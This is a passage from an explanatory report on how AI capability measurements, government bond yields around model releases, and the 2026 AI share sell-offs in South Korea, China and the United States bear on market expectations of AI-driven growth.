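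However, progress may have been relatively slow in the period before GPT-5. METR found that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast in the year after October 2025 as in the 19 months before. But METR also warned that the earlier pace might have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People who sensed a lull in mid-2025 may therefore have been partly right about the recent past, but they were wrong to expect it to continue.

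Newport's narrower point, that training for reasoning helps most with particular kinds of task, has held up better. The time horizon is measured on tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and it also depends on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was only 27 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time.

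*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The new tests included open-ended tasks, such as designing an evaluation of AI that METR's staff would find useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the models' designs passed and that the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its employees' real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

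But AI is also improving at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and that in October they succeeded at 46%. Their time horizon on such work was therefore roughly two to four hours, about the same as METR's estimate for GPT-5 on tidier tasks 14 months earlier. If other workplaces are similar, people who judge AI by their own jobs will see each advance more than a year after it appears on METR's chart.

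Personal experience can also make AI seem better than it is. In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR let experienced programmers use AI on some of their tasks but not on others. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it, but believed it had made them faster.

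## What bond prices say about expected growth from AI

Investors who lend for 30 years lose money if they badly misjudge what the economy will be like in the 2050s. Some economists therefore study government bonds to find out whether these investors expect AI to transform the economy. In the standard theory, investors who expected this would demand higher interest rates. But long-term rates have tended to fall around the releases of major AI models, and economists disagree about why.

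### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers two extreme outcomes, one in which AI raises economic growth above 30% a year and one in which it causes human extinction. People who expect to be many times richer in 20 years have little reason to save, because an extra $1,000 will matter much less to them then, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save. In both cases people would save less and try to borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer a higher real interest rate.

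The simplest version of the theory is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. *ρ* measures impatience, or how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later, and a risk of extinction raises it. *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar if *γ* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if *γ* is 2.

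If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year raises the real interest rate from 3% to 11%. Expected growth of 30% would raise it to 31%.

A change of this size would be disastrous for anyone who already owned long-term bonds, because a bond's payments are fixed. Take a bond that pays $30 a year for 30 years and then returns $1,000, with all payments adjusted for inflation. When investors require a real return of 3%, it is worth $1,000. When they require 11%, it is worth

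30 × (1 − 1.11⁻³⁰) / 0.11 + 1,000 / 1.11³⁰ ≈ $304,

so its owner has lost about 70%. The return that a buyer earns at the current price is the bond's yield, which rises when the price falls.

If investors expected the rapid growth to start only after 20 years, the yield on a 20-year bond would stay at 3%, while the yield on a bond with a single payment in 30 years would be about 5.6%. Comparing bonds of different lengths could therefore show when investors expect growth to speed up.

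A small chance of transformative AI has little effect on bond yields. A promise of $1,000 in 30 years is worth $412 today at an interest rate of 3% and $44 at 11%. If 3% is the rate under ordinary growth and 11% the rate under rapid growth, investors who gave rapid growth a 10% chance would pay about $375, a yield of 3.3%. A 10% chance of extinction before the payment would have a similar effect. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider a transformation likely, but not that they have ruled it out.

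In the January 2023 post that introduced the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong.

Chow and colleagues' evidence for the link between growth and interest rates comes from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth over the next ten years to be one percentage point higher than before, real interest rates were about half a point higher on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in interest rates. The researchers also left out forecast revisions of more than half a point between surveys, so their results are weak evidence of what an eight-point jump would do.

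Expecting faster growth doesn't always raise interest rates. If people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbors', growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if AI creates new products so desirable that an extra dollar stays as valuable as before. Uncertainty lowers interest rates, because people who fear that AI might make them poorer save more.

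### Why share prices are a poorer signal

AI companies' share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices as a measure of what investors expect from AI. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth might make them more valuable, so the two expectations could offset each other in share prices. Expecting either one raises interest rates. A government could also nationalize the technology, and, as Halperin pointed out after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the leading AI companies may be unlisted or earn only modest profits.

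Even if companies kept all the gains, faster growth might not raise share prices in general. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, putting the Ramsey rule into the simple price formula, *P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*), with *D* again as next year's payment, gives

*P* = *D* / [*ρ* + (*γ* − 1)*g*].

If *γ* is 1, growth has no effect on the price, because investors discount the larger dividends at a correspondingly higher rate. If *γ* is 2 and *ρ* is still 1%, raising growth from 2% to 10% cuts the justified price from 33 to 9 times next year's dividend. Economists disagree about whether *γ* is above or below 1, so they can't be sure whether faster growth should raise or lower share prices.

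### How yields moved around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether news about AI affects bonds by comparing yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) before and after major AI companies released new models. Andrews and Farboodi published a much larger version in July 2026.

| | September 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
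| Release dates | 15 | 30 |
| Period | 2023 and 2024 | November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Companies | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI |
| Trading days on each side of a release | 15 | 15 or 30 |
| Fall in long-term yields | Median above 0.1 percentage points | Average above 0.1 points for some bonds |
| Main interpretation | Investors expect slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes | Investors may take transformation seriously, but the effect on expected growth is unclear |

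A fall of 0.1 points is tiny compared with the eight-point rise in the example, but it adds about 3% to the price of a bond with a single payment in 30 years. Yields also fell on inflation-protected Treasuries, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. Andrews told MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he had thought growth expectations might rise, and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising". (The article says that bond prices fell, but they rose, since yields fell.)

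For the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi chose the four companies whose models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They included only major updates to each company's main series, such as GPT or Claude. Because some releases came within days of each other, they used a regression to divide the movement in yields among overlapping windows.

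To test whether chance could explain the result, they drew random dates, as many in each year as there were real releases, and measured how yields had moved around them. They repeated this 5,000 times. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the probability of such an extreme result was about 4% with the 15-day window and 13% with the 30-day window. Because companies may time their releases in response to each other, they ran a second test that kept the release dates but shifted the record of yields backward and forward by up to 199 trading days. This gave probabilities of 8% and 15%. The evidence for a fall in yields is therefore fairly good over the shorter window and weak over the longer one.

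They then separated good news about AI progress from bad by checking whether the median forecast for Metaculus's harder AGI question, which requires an AI to assemble a model car, moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases, with probabilities of 0.7% and 4% in the test with random dates, but didn't change significantly around the other 13.

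If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 releases weren't bad news. Metaculus also has a question on whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, and the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But almost all of this difference came from releases in 2022 and 2023, after which the forecast was too close to 100% to rise much.

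The timing is also odd, because yields began to fall two or three weeks before the typical release. Outside experts had early access to some models, but METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did. Testing that starts this late can't explain the whole fall.

### What lower yields might mean

The 2025 version used a simple model with one representative investor. In that model, falling yields mean that the investor expects slower growth or considers extreme outcomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi call these outcomes "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (unlimited plenty). Bond prices can't be used to tell the two apart, because money would be useless in both.

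This model requires changes in belief that are too large to be convincing. With *γ* at 2, the 30 releases in the 2026 version would together have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, so investors who had expected 2% growth would now expect only about 0.5%. Alternatively, the releases would have lowered the annual chance of doom or bliss by 2.9 percentage points, so that chance must have started at 2.9% or more, which amounts to nearly 60% over 30 years. Few investors can have believed that in November 2022. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the estimates may seem surprisingly large, and their new version gives more space to explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth.

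One such explanation is that the people who buy safe bonds may not share in the growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% but the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. AI makes owners of risky assets such as shares richer, while others may earn less from their work. If those others are the main buyers of safe bonds, they save more because they expect to be poorer, and their extra saving lowers interest rates even during a boom.

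The result depends heavily on how the model distributes the gains. In Maresca's (2025) model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, each household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and expecting transformative AI raises interest rates substantially.

The economist Ricardo Caballero offers a related explanation, in which AI mainly enriches people who are already wealthy, without necessarily making anyone poorer. Because wealthy people save a larger share of what they have than others do, more money is available to lend, and interest rates fall.

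Another explanation is that growth makes Treasuries safer by improving the US government's ability to pay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 paper by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, argues that growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. Rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets, whereas spending on Medicare depends mostly on how many people turn 65. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth were 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, and faster growth would have the opposite effect.

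Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, even after allowing for the higher real interest rates that growth would bring. They estimate that yields would fall by about 0.7 points, although a later passage in their article implies a full point. They also found that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points around 17 AI releases. On their figures, a typical release would have to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 points a year to explain that fall.

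This change in beliefs is far more believable than those in the simple model. It also weakens the claim that investors take transformation seriously, because ordinary good news about productivity would be enough to move yields this much.

But some evidence counts against this explanation. If investors had come to see the government as a safer borrower, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price. The gap between corporate bond and Treasury yields should also have widened, since only the government's finances would have improved, yet it didn't widen around the releases that brought forecasts of AGI forward. This second test is less clear, because good news about AI may make companies look safer too.

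The calculation also assumes that Congress would not give the money away. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s. Their estimates also rely on rules of thumb for ordinary growth, and tax revenue might respond quite differently if AI shifted income from wages to profits.

### Open and closed models

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) added many more open-weight models (those that anyone can download and modify, such as DeepSeek-R1) to the 2025 study. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a closed model and rose by about the same amount around the typical release of an open one. Across all 47 releases combined, the effect was roughly zero.

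Open and closed models use similar technology, so the technology can't easily explain the difference. Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from China, but neither fact explained the pattern. Investors may have been thinking about who would benefit. A closed model could concentrate the gains in a few companies, as in Maresca's 2026 economic model, while an open one could spread them more widely. Businesses might also borrow to buy equipment for running open models themselves, which would push interest rates up.

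The result fits poorly with the explanation based on public finances, because an open model that makes the economy more productive should raise tax revenue and lower yields, just as a closed model would. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which raises doubts about the role of AGI forecasts. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their newer sample, yields still fell around the releases that moved the date earlier, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

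### Few events, other news and fallible investors

Thirty releases is a small sample, and they are not independent of each other. Sixteen came in 2025. With a window of 30 trading days on each side of a release, an average trading day that year fell within nearly four windows, so the regression had few ordinary days for comparison. Dropping any single release made little difference to the main result, but dropping certain pairs or groups of three made it statistically insignificant.

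Long windows also include a lot of news unrelated to AI. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic released models on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and still found that yields on longer-term bonds fell. But these controls can't capture everything that moves interest rates over 12 weeks.

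*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using windows of only three days. It studies the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Across the paper's four estimates, this rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around 26 AI releases, or about 0.01 points per release. This supports the finding that rates fall around AI news, but the effect on expectations of the distant future is much smaller than the changes in yields suggest. The paper also corrects the release date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Andrews and Farboodi had put seven weeks too late.

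Over the same years, interest rates rose. Christensen and Rudebusch found that the natural rate had risen about one percentage point from its low in 2020 or 2021. Rates fell around AI releases, so the releases can't explain this rise. But investors may also learn about AI on other days, from company reports or from using the products, and an event study of releases would miss this.

Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007. Real yields had risen while expected inflation stayed fairly stable, as the Ramsey rule predicts if investors start to expect rapid growth. But government deficits and heavy corporate borrowing for data centers also raise real yields, even if the growth never comes. The level of interest rates alone therefore doesn't show what investors expect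 from AI, unless rates rise so far that nothing else could explain it.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses large technology companies' investment instead of bond prices to study expected growth. It argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. Andrews and Farboodi describe the result as evidence of high but very uncertain growth expectations. This can be consistent with the bond evidence, because executives who decide to build data centers may be more optimistic about AI than the pension funds and insurers that buy Treasuries.

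Bond investors could also be wrong about AI. Stock investors, for example, took a month to react to DeepSeek's published costs. As with a suspected bubble, people who know better may be unable to correct the price. Someone who expected rapid growth in the 2040s could bet against long-term bonds, but might have to wait many years for others to agree. Someone who expected extinction could gain only by borrowing money and spending it now, and few people can borrow enough to move the price of US government debt.

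## The AI investment boom and the share falls of 2026

Bond prices give little sign that investors expect AI to transform the economy, but share prices rose for years because investors hoped AI would be very profitable. In 2026 AI shares fell sharply in South Korea, then in China and then in the United States, and many people concluded that a bubble was bursting. The argument for a bubble is that companies are spending far more on AI than customers will soon pay for it, that suppliers and lenders make demand look stronger than it is, and that share prices were too high to allow for disappointing results.

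### Spending, revenue and earlier booms

In February 2026, Futurism (2026) reported a prediction that big technology companies would spend $650 billion on AI that year. Amazon alone planned to spend $200 billion, and its shares fell when it announced the plan. In a Bank of America survey of 162 fund managers that month, 35% said companies were investing too much, the highest proportion in 20 years.

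Spending on this scale needs a lot of revenue to justify it. If equipment costs *K* and lasts *n* years, and investors require an annual return of *r*, then each year it has to earn

*R* = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ),

after electricity and other running costs. At a required return of 8%, $650 billion of equipment that lasts six years must earn about $141 billion a year. Another year of spending at the same rate would add as much again.

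OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year in November 2025, when Altman put its data center commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. The company expected to lose money through 2028, including $74 billion that year, and to make large profits in 2030. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are safer because they can also use their data centers for advertising, search and ordinary cloud computing.

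The Wall Street Journal compared the AI boom with earlier ones in September 2026:

| Investment boom | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| AI | 3.6% |
| Railroads in the 1800s | 2.2% |
| Internet, 1996–2003 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways in the 1950s | 1.1% |

Whether an investment boom pays off depends partly on how long the equipment lasts, and can't be judged from the boom's size. A railroad could use its track for decades while it waited for traffic to grow. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed. Internet traffic eventually caught up, but by then many of the companies had gone bankrupt and other companies had bought their cable cheaply. A data center full of chips would lose much more of its value during such a wait than track or cable did.

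### How Nvidia supports its own customer

Critics also question how much of the demand for chips is independent of the companies that sell them. In circular financing, a supplier invests in its customers, lends to them or guarantees their payments. For example, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the lease payments on a data center campus in Ohio for OpenAI, which buys its chips, according to an opinion piece in Fortune, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026).

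A guarantee like this makes it easier to build the campus. Lenders want to know who will pay the rent for many years, and OpenAI is losing money. If Nvidia promises to pay when OpenAI can't, the developer can borrow more cheaply. OpenAI then gets room for more chips, which Nvidia can sell to it. Nvidia also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, so some of the money OpenAI spends on chips may have come from Nvidia.

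This is not improper in itself. Carmakers lend money to people who buy their cars, and a supplier that knows its customer well may be right to take a risk a bank would refuse. If Nvidia expects a 10% chance of having to pay half of the $105 billion, the guarantee costs it about $5 billion on average, which could be a reasonable price for a very large order. The full guarantee is only slightly more than the $96 billion of revenue Nvidia reported in August for a single quarter.

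Nvidia risks taking several losses at once. It might have to pay OpenAI's rent just when OpenAI had stopped buying chips and Nvidia's stake in OpenAI had lost much of its value. Other customers might be in trouble for the same reason. Telecom equipment makers had the same problem after 2000, when customers they had lent money to went bankrupt.

Circular financing also makes sales a poorer guide to demand. Money can go around the loop for a while, but it can't produce a lasting profit unless people outside the loop pay for AI. Spending on AI by businesses and consumers is therefore better evidence of demand than AI companies' spending on chips.

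Nvidia has agreed that through 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell, but this has not reassured everyone. Minevich reports that the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds passed 16% in October, and that Reuters put the company's chance of default within five years at nearly 63%.

The two figures are consistent. If government bonds yield 5%, lenders are asking for another 11 percentage points to cover the risk of default. Suppose that they would get back 40% of their money after a default and lose 60%. They then break even if the chance of default is about 11 / 0.6 ≈ 18% a year, and the chance of at least one default in five years is

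1 − (1 − 0.18)⁵ ≈ 63%.

The true chance is probably lower, because lenders also charge for bearing uncertainty. But even half that chance would be high for a company that rents out computing power during a shortage.

### From cash to debt

The large technology companies paid for the first years of the boom mainly out of their profits, but by 2026 they were borrowing heavily. Alphabet, which owns Google, sold a 100-year bond. According to Minevich, Morgan Stanley expects companies to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total.

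A company can take on obligations that don't appear as debt in its accounts, for example by signing a long lease on an unfinished data center or setting up a separate company to borrow the money. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal put such commitments at about $3 trillion. In September, Oracle, one of the heaviest borrowers, sent a notice to the developer of a New Mexico data center to try to delay payments. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record in October.

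Debt changes who loses money if the spending turns out to be a mistake. If Google pays cash for a data center that nobody needs, its shareholders lose money but Google survives. A smaller company that borrowed to build the same data center may go bankrupt. Its lender may be a private credit fund, which lends outside the ordinary banking system. That fund may have borrowed from a bank, so the losses can spread to people who never bought an AI share.

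In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI shares might be overvalued and could fall sharply, and the head of the International Monetary Fund, Kristalina Georgieva, compared the mood to that of the dot-com boom. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, warned in May 2026 that investors in private credit could suffer sizeable losses. By the Federal Reserve's October meeting, nearly all of its officials were concerned about AI debt and "complex and opaque financing structures".

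The warnings were little help in predicting when shares would fall. US shares kept rising for a year after the Bank of England's warning and reached a record on October 6, 2026. But a central bank's main concern is how much damage a fall would do, and the potential damage grew as companies borrowed more.

### How long the chips last

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, a practice called depreciation. Chips that cost $100 billion add about $33 billion a year to its costs if it expects to use them for three years, or about $17 billion a year if it expects to use them for six. The table shows the effect on a company that earns $40 billion a year from these chips before depreciation.

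| Billions of dollars a year | Chips last three years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 33 | 17 |
| Reported profit | 7 | 23 |
| Earnings needed for an 8% return | 39 | 22 |

The accounting choice doesn't change how much cash the company has. If it assumes its chips will last three years and they last six, it will report low profits at first and high ones later. But if it assumes six years and they last three, it will overstate its early profits and have to write off the rest of the chips' cost when it replaces them.

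In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their chips would remain useful. Chips rarely wear out in three years, but newer ones may do the same work with much less electricity. Even then, it makes sense to keep using an old chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Old chips can also do easier work, such as answering simple questions, while new ones train the next model. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed lifetime of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta extended its own to five and a half.

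The lifetime of a chip therefore depends partly on the boom. While computing power is scarce, customers will rent old chips because they can't get new ones. If demand weakened, rents would fall, and owners would switch off the least efficient chips first. Companies could then find that they had underestimated their costs just as their revenue was falling.

### The case against a bubble

Defenders of AI share prices can point out that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon make large profits, as few dot-com companies ever did, and that most of their money comes from customers who can afford to pay. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs has argued that the largest companies' shares rose because their profits did, and that their prices relative to expected earnings were well below dot-com levels. Morgan Stanley found that the median large American company had about three times as much cash flow and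 capital in reserve as in earlier bubbles. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, also contrasted AI companies' real revenue with the dot-com era.

In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that demand for AI computing exceeded supply and that prices were rising. The shortage is a major difference from the telecom boom, when companies built cable that nobody used. DeepSeek's cheap model in 2025 had made investors doubt the need for so many chips, but Nvidia's sales kept growing.

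The American market as a whole also did not look very expensive after the fall. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, stood at about 17 times expected earnings on December 1, its lowest multiple since 2023, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). In late 2025 it had stood at 23 times. If companies paid all their earnings to shareholders and investors required a return of 8%, then under the simple price formula a multiple of 17 would require growth of about 2% a year, and a multiple of 23 would require 3.7%. Real companies reinvest some of their earnings, so they need to grow faster, but neither multiple requires anything close to explosive growth.

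Shares looked more expensive by other measures. The Shiller ratio, which compares prices with average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, passed 40 in 2025 for the first time since the dot-com crash. This ratio makes companies look expensive when their profits have recently grown fast, so it overstates how expensive Nvidia is if its new profits last. A ratio based on expected earnings makes shares look too cheap if the forecasts are too high.

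Depreciation makes this problem worse. If Nvidia sells $100 billion of chips at a profit of $60 billion, it reports the whole profit at once, while a buyer that assumes the chips will last six years reports a cost of only about $17 billion in the first year. Their combined profits rise by $43 billion before the chips have earned anything. When spending on chips stops growing, this boost fades, but buyers must keep reporting the cost of chips they already bought. High profits during a building boom are therefore good evidence that chipmakers are doing well but weaker evidence that the investment will earn back its cost.

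Similar caution applies to the shortage of computing, because some customers are AI companies that pay with investors' money. They might want much less if they had to charge their own users enough to cover the cost. Still, overbuilding does not normally produce a shortage with rising prices, so anyone who thinks there was a bubble in 2026 has to argue that demand will fall later.

### What AI has done for productivity

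In the long run, businesses will pay for AI only if it makes them more productive. In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of executives that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, about 90% of firms reported that AI had not yet affected their employment or productivity. But executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

These expectations are modest compared with the spending. US output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so a rise of 0.8% is worth about $240 billion. If AI suppliers needed $141 billion a year to pay for the equipment they bought in 2026, they would have to collect more than half of that gain. The comparison is rough, because the companies sell AI worldwide and customers can also pay for it with what they save on wages. The survey also came before most of the year's advances. Still, the comparison suggests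 that investors expected much more from AI than the average executive did.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Harvard economist Jason Furman separated the effect of building data centers from the effect of using AI, and estimated that the construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money goes to imports. When a company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, American investment rises by $30,000, but statisticians subtract $30,000 for the import, so GDP doesn't change. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said in February that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025.

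Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the effect of the stock market boom, since people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. About half of the gain could therefore disappear if share prices fell and stayed low. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". That is a fair description of the evidence, but we would also expect such signs early on if firms need years to reorganize their work, as they did with electricity. Investors can't tell from this evidence whether AI companies will get their money back before their debts fall due.

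### South Korea in June and July

South Korea's stock market was more exposed to AI than almost any other. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make the memory chips that AI data centers need, made up more than half the value of its main index, the Kospi. The index had more than doubled by June. Small investors bought about $54 billion of shares in May and June, according to Business Standard's *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee*, which quotes one man who had borrowed against his apartment to trade.

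Many investors used funds that promised to multiply the daily gains or losses on a single company's shares. Such a fund has to buy when the shares rise and sell when they fall. Suppose investors put $100 into a fund that doubles daily returns, and the fund borrows another $100 to hold $200 of shares. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $180 and the investors' stake is worth $80. The fund then has to sell $20 of shares to bring its holding down to $160, twice the stake. If many funds do this at once, they push the price down further and have to sell again. Brokers add to the selling when they close the accounts of customers who can't cover their loans.

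The Kospi reached its record close on June 22, the same day the head of the market regulator said officials might have approved these funds too quickly. Business Today's *Black Tuesday for Kospi* (2026) describes a fall of nearly 10% on June 23, when borrowing to buy shares was at a record high. The worst days came in late July. On July 28 the index fell almost 11%, and trading stopped for a time. ABC News' *South Korea’s Kospi index sinks more than 9% on heavy selling* (2026) attributes the turmoil to doubts that the AI boom would last.

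The next day, SK Hynix reported that its profit had risen six-fold, but investors had expected even more and its shares fell 9.6%, as Hunter, Wee and Lee recount in *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records*. Estimates of the total loss ranged from $2 trillion to $2.18 trillion.

News reports often said that the Kospi had crashed 44%. Avcioglu (2026) explains in *South Korean stocks erase about $2T as AI-led selloff deepens* that this figure compares the intraday high on June 19 with the intraday low on July 29. Based on closing levels, the index had fallen 38.6% by July 30. Avcioglu also mentions competition from Chinese memory-chip makers, a cause unrelated to demand for AI.

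On July 31 the index rose 18%, but the recovery didn't last. According to Business Today's *From 116% rally to just 17% gains*, its gain for the year had shrunk from 116% in June to 17% by late November. That left the index about 12% lower than at the end of July's panic. Over the same months, analysts raised their forecasts of Korean companies' earnings by nearly 32%. Investors were therefore paying only about 41% as much for each unit of expected earnings as in June (1.17 / 2.16 / 1.32 ≈ 0.41).

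Borrowing can explain how fast the Kospi fell in July, but not why it was even lower four months later, when most of the forced selling should have been over. Investors had apparently decided that the chipmakers' profits were close to a peak, whatever analysts predicted. The fear is reasonable in the memory business, where companies tend to build too many factories when prices are high.

### China by October

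Chinese shares fell more gradually. The STAR50, an index of leading AI and chip companies, fell 40% in less than four months, wiping out about $480 billion, according to NDTV's *In China, The AI Bubble Has Already Burst*, a Reuters report from October 26. There was no obvious trigger, though traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States would ban Chinese equipment from data centers.

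Chinese share prices are the best evidence of a bubble in any of the three countries. At its peak, the STAR50 stood at nearly 250 times the past year's earnings, compared with about 30 times for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large American companies, most of them in technology. If investors require a return of 8%, a multiple of 250 implies that earnings will grow by about 7.6% a year forever, even if the companies pay out everything they earn. At that rate, their profits would eventually exceed China's entire output. Very fast growth for ten or 15 years could also justify the price, but investors would have to be confident that nearly all of the companies would achieve it.

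Many buyers do not seem to have made such a calculation. When the robot maker Unitree sold its first shares, small investors tried to buy 8,000 times as many as were available to them. The shares began trading in August and had lost half their value by late October.

The index still stood at about 100 times earnings after the fall. With unchanged earnings, a 40% fall in prices would have reduced the ratio only to 150. If prices and the ratio peaked at the same time, earnings must therefore have grown by about half while shares were falling. In China, as in South Korea, prices fell even though companies were making more money.

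However, China had not overbuilt on the American scale. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites an estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers in 2025 as Chinese companies did. The Chinese bubble was mainly in share prices, so savers lost money on their shares, but it did not leave behind empty buildings and unpaid loans.

### The United States in November

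American shares peaked on October 6. They fell in the first week of November but soon recovered most of the loss. *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (Choe, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares rose 24.7% in one day. The S&P 500 then fell on seven trading days in a row.

The worst day was Friday, November 20. The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff* reports that the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell 5.3%. Nvidia fell 13.8%. The S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its record, a fall usually called a correction. The figures for total falls since October 6 are from *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

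| Index or share | Period | Fall from record |
|---|---|---|
| Kospi (South Korea) | June 22 to July 30 | 38.6% |
| STAR50 (China) | July to October 26 | 40% |
| S&P 500 | October 6 to November 20 | 11.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | October 6 to November 20 | 17.9% |
| Nvidia | October 6 to November 20 | 47.5% |

Reporters gave at least five reasons for the American fall, and the timing and pattern of prices help to separate them.

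Doubts about the returns on AI spending fit the pattern best. At midday on November 20, most shares in the S&P 500 were rising while AI shares fell, according to Scripps News' *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls*. The maker of Cheerios was up almost 5%. The selling spread in the afternoon, and by the close almost four shares had fallen for each one that rose on the New York Stock Exchange. Caterpillar fell 5%, partly because it sells backup generators to data centers.

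Interest rates probably lowered share prices over the whole period. Inflation in October was higher than expected, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December. In the simple price formula, with growth of 6%, raising the required return from 8% to 8.5% cuts the justified price from 50 to 40 times next year's payment. Shares that depend on distant profits fall most. In The National's *Anthropic's post-IPO slide shows hype not enough to ease AI investor fears* (2026), Mathieu Racheter of the bank Julius Baer said that scarce capital was limiting what investors would pay even for strong earnings. But rates can't explain the fall on November 20, because the yield on ten-year government bonds dropped that day from 5.04% to 4.93% as investors moved into safer assets.

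Nvidia also had problems specific to the company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, the day the S&P 500's seven-day fall began, after revelations about his relationship with a woman whom US officials accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he gave her no confidential information and doesn't believe she was a spy. Reports emerged on November 20 that US authorities were investigating Nvidia's accounting. If Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500 in October, the fall in its shares accounts for almost 4 of the 11.6 percentage points that the index lost.

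Nvidia's rivals Advanced Micro Devices and Broadcom were each down more than 11% at midday on November 20, even though a scandal at Nvidia should have helped them. Investors must have been worried about demand for AI chips in general, or about what an accounting inquiry at Nvidia might reveal about its customers.

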